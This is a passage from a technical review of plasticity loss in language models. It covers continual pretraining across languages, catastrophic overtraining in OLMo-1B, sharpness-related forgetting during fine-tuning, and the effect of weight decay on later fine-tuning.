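Removing the changes altogether didn't prevent the loss of plasticity either. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and each eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens of the mixture to become slower than at its first test, compared with 320 billion in the rotation. Sudden changes might therefore speed up the loss, but the comparison is rough because the first tests came at different points in training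 (5 billion and 40 billion tokens). If language models lose plasticity even on data that doesn't change, making changes gradual is unlikely to solve the problem completely.

The usual warning signs matched the decline in learning no better here than in image classifiers. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average size of the weights fell between the eighth and twentieth cycles while learning got worse. In the 12-million-parameter model, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, but performance continued to decline. Neither the number of attention heads that spread their attention almost evenly nor the number that concentrated it on very few tokens matched the decline consistently.

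### When a model reads each text once

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured only held-out loss. In an image experiment, that measure alone would not show which of the two failures had occurred, because a classifier is trained on each image many times and can memorise it. They trained their language models on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese in a single pass. Apart from duplicates in the data, every batch was new to the model, so the training loss on each batch, computed before the update, was also a loss on unseen text.

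The train-test gap should therefore be close to zero for both a previously trained model and a fresh one. The training deficit and the test deficit are then nearly equal, by the identity given at the beginning. A model that has become slower to learn Vietnamese does worse on both training and test text, so the distinction between the two failures matters little in practice. It matters again in fine-tuning, where a model usually makes several passes over a small dataset.

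There is less evidence about trainability in fine-tuning. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems, programming problems and general questions, one after another, for 20 epochs each. Later tasks were only mildly harder to fit, so the loss of plasticity was limited. Three tasks may be too few to show a larger loss, since small networks often become harder to train only after dozens.

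### Longer pretraining, worse fine-tuning

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of longer pretraining when fine-tuning stays the same. They took saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions.

Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning, the copy of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions, than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it performed about as well as a copy with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, and it appeared beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens. They did not find it in OLMo's 7-billion-parameter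 version at up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had far fewer tokens per parameter, so it may not have trained for long enough to show the effect.

The saved copies came from a single run whose learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in training length. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They fine-tuned the models on ten datasets and chose the learning rate that worked best for each new task. In the main experiments, which used models with 30 million parameters, long pretraining eventually worsened held-out performance on two of the six new tasks they highlight. For four of the six, it worsened the fine-tuned model's predictions of ordinary web text.

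They trace the problem to increasing fragility. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, it did more harm to models with longer pretraining. They analyse a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. With $d$ inputs and noise of size $\gamma$, learning a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ changes the loss after the noise by at least

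$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

The feature improves the network's predictions but also makes them more sensitive to noise. With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, so any feature weaker than 0.5 makes the predictions worse overall once noise is added. Longer pretraining adds weaker and weaker features, and eventually each new one makes the noisy network worse.

### A third failure?

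Overtraining fits neither definition of lost plasticity well. Both definitions compare a previously trained network with a fresh one, whereas Springer and colleagues compared a model with an earlier version of itself. A fresh billion-parameter model trained only on a few hundred thousand instructions would almost certainly do far worse than either version. Their results therefore need not contradict the 2025 workshop paper that found no harm from warm-starting foundation models, since a pretrained model can do much better than a fresh one even if less pretraining would have been better still.

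Much of the damage is forgetting. Instruction data doesn't teach the science that ARC tests, so a lower ARC score after fine-tuning means the model has lost something it knew. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, more pretraining kept improving its scores on those questions while some of its older abilities declined. Even the lower AlpacaEval score could come from forgetting, since good answers draw on general knowledge. The two small-model tasks with worse held-out performance are better evidence of lost plasticity, but without training scores it is impossible to tell whether the models lost trainability or the ability to generalise.

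Overtrained models may change too easily. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) describe them as more prone to learning new features and forgetting old ones. They link this to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining, which lets a model settle in a sharper region of the loss surface. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant. When the rate began to fall, sharpness and the amount forgotten in fine-tuning rose abruptly. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished at a learning rate of zero, so the final rate can't explain the differences between them, although longer runs spent more steps at low rates.

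Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models at the billion-parameter scale with different learning rates. At the same training loss, higher rates caused more forgetting. This seems to conflict with the advice for warm-started classifiers, but a high learning rate helped there by replacing old features that were learned from a small sample and may be poor. A language model's old features come from trillions of tokens and are the reason for reusing it.

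*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that this fragility is a separate problem. Their method moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss before computing each update, which steers training toward flatter minima. They pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on computer code. At the same held-out loss on code, the loss on the original pretraining data rose by 0.1 with their method and by 0.5 with ordinary pretraining. Because both models had learned the new task equally well, they would have scored the same on a test of plasticity.

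Weight decay during pretraining seems to improve a language model's performance on tasks it is later fine-tuned on. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of decay, then fine-tuned them on reasoning and other tasks. More decay than the usual 0.1 led to better results after fine-tuning. In a billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a decay of 0.3 gave a slightly worse pretraining loss than 0.1 (2.621 against 2.609) but noticeably better reasoning after fine-tuning.

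Tessa Han and colleagues define plasticity by performance on the new task's test questions, so the gain could come from better fitting, better generalisation or a more useful starting point. Stronger weight decay also narrowed the gap between training and validation loss during pretraining, which suggests the models had memorised less. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 throughout and suggest stronger limits on weight growth as a possible remedy. Repeating their language rotation with stronger decay would show whether the change delays the turning point.
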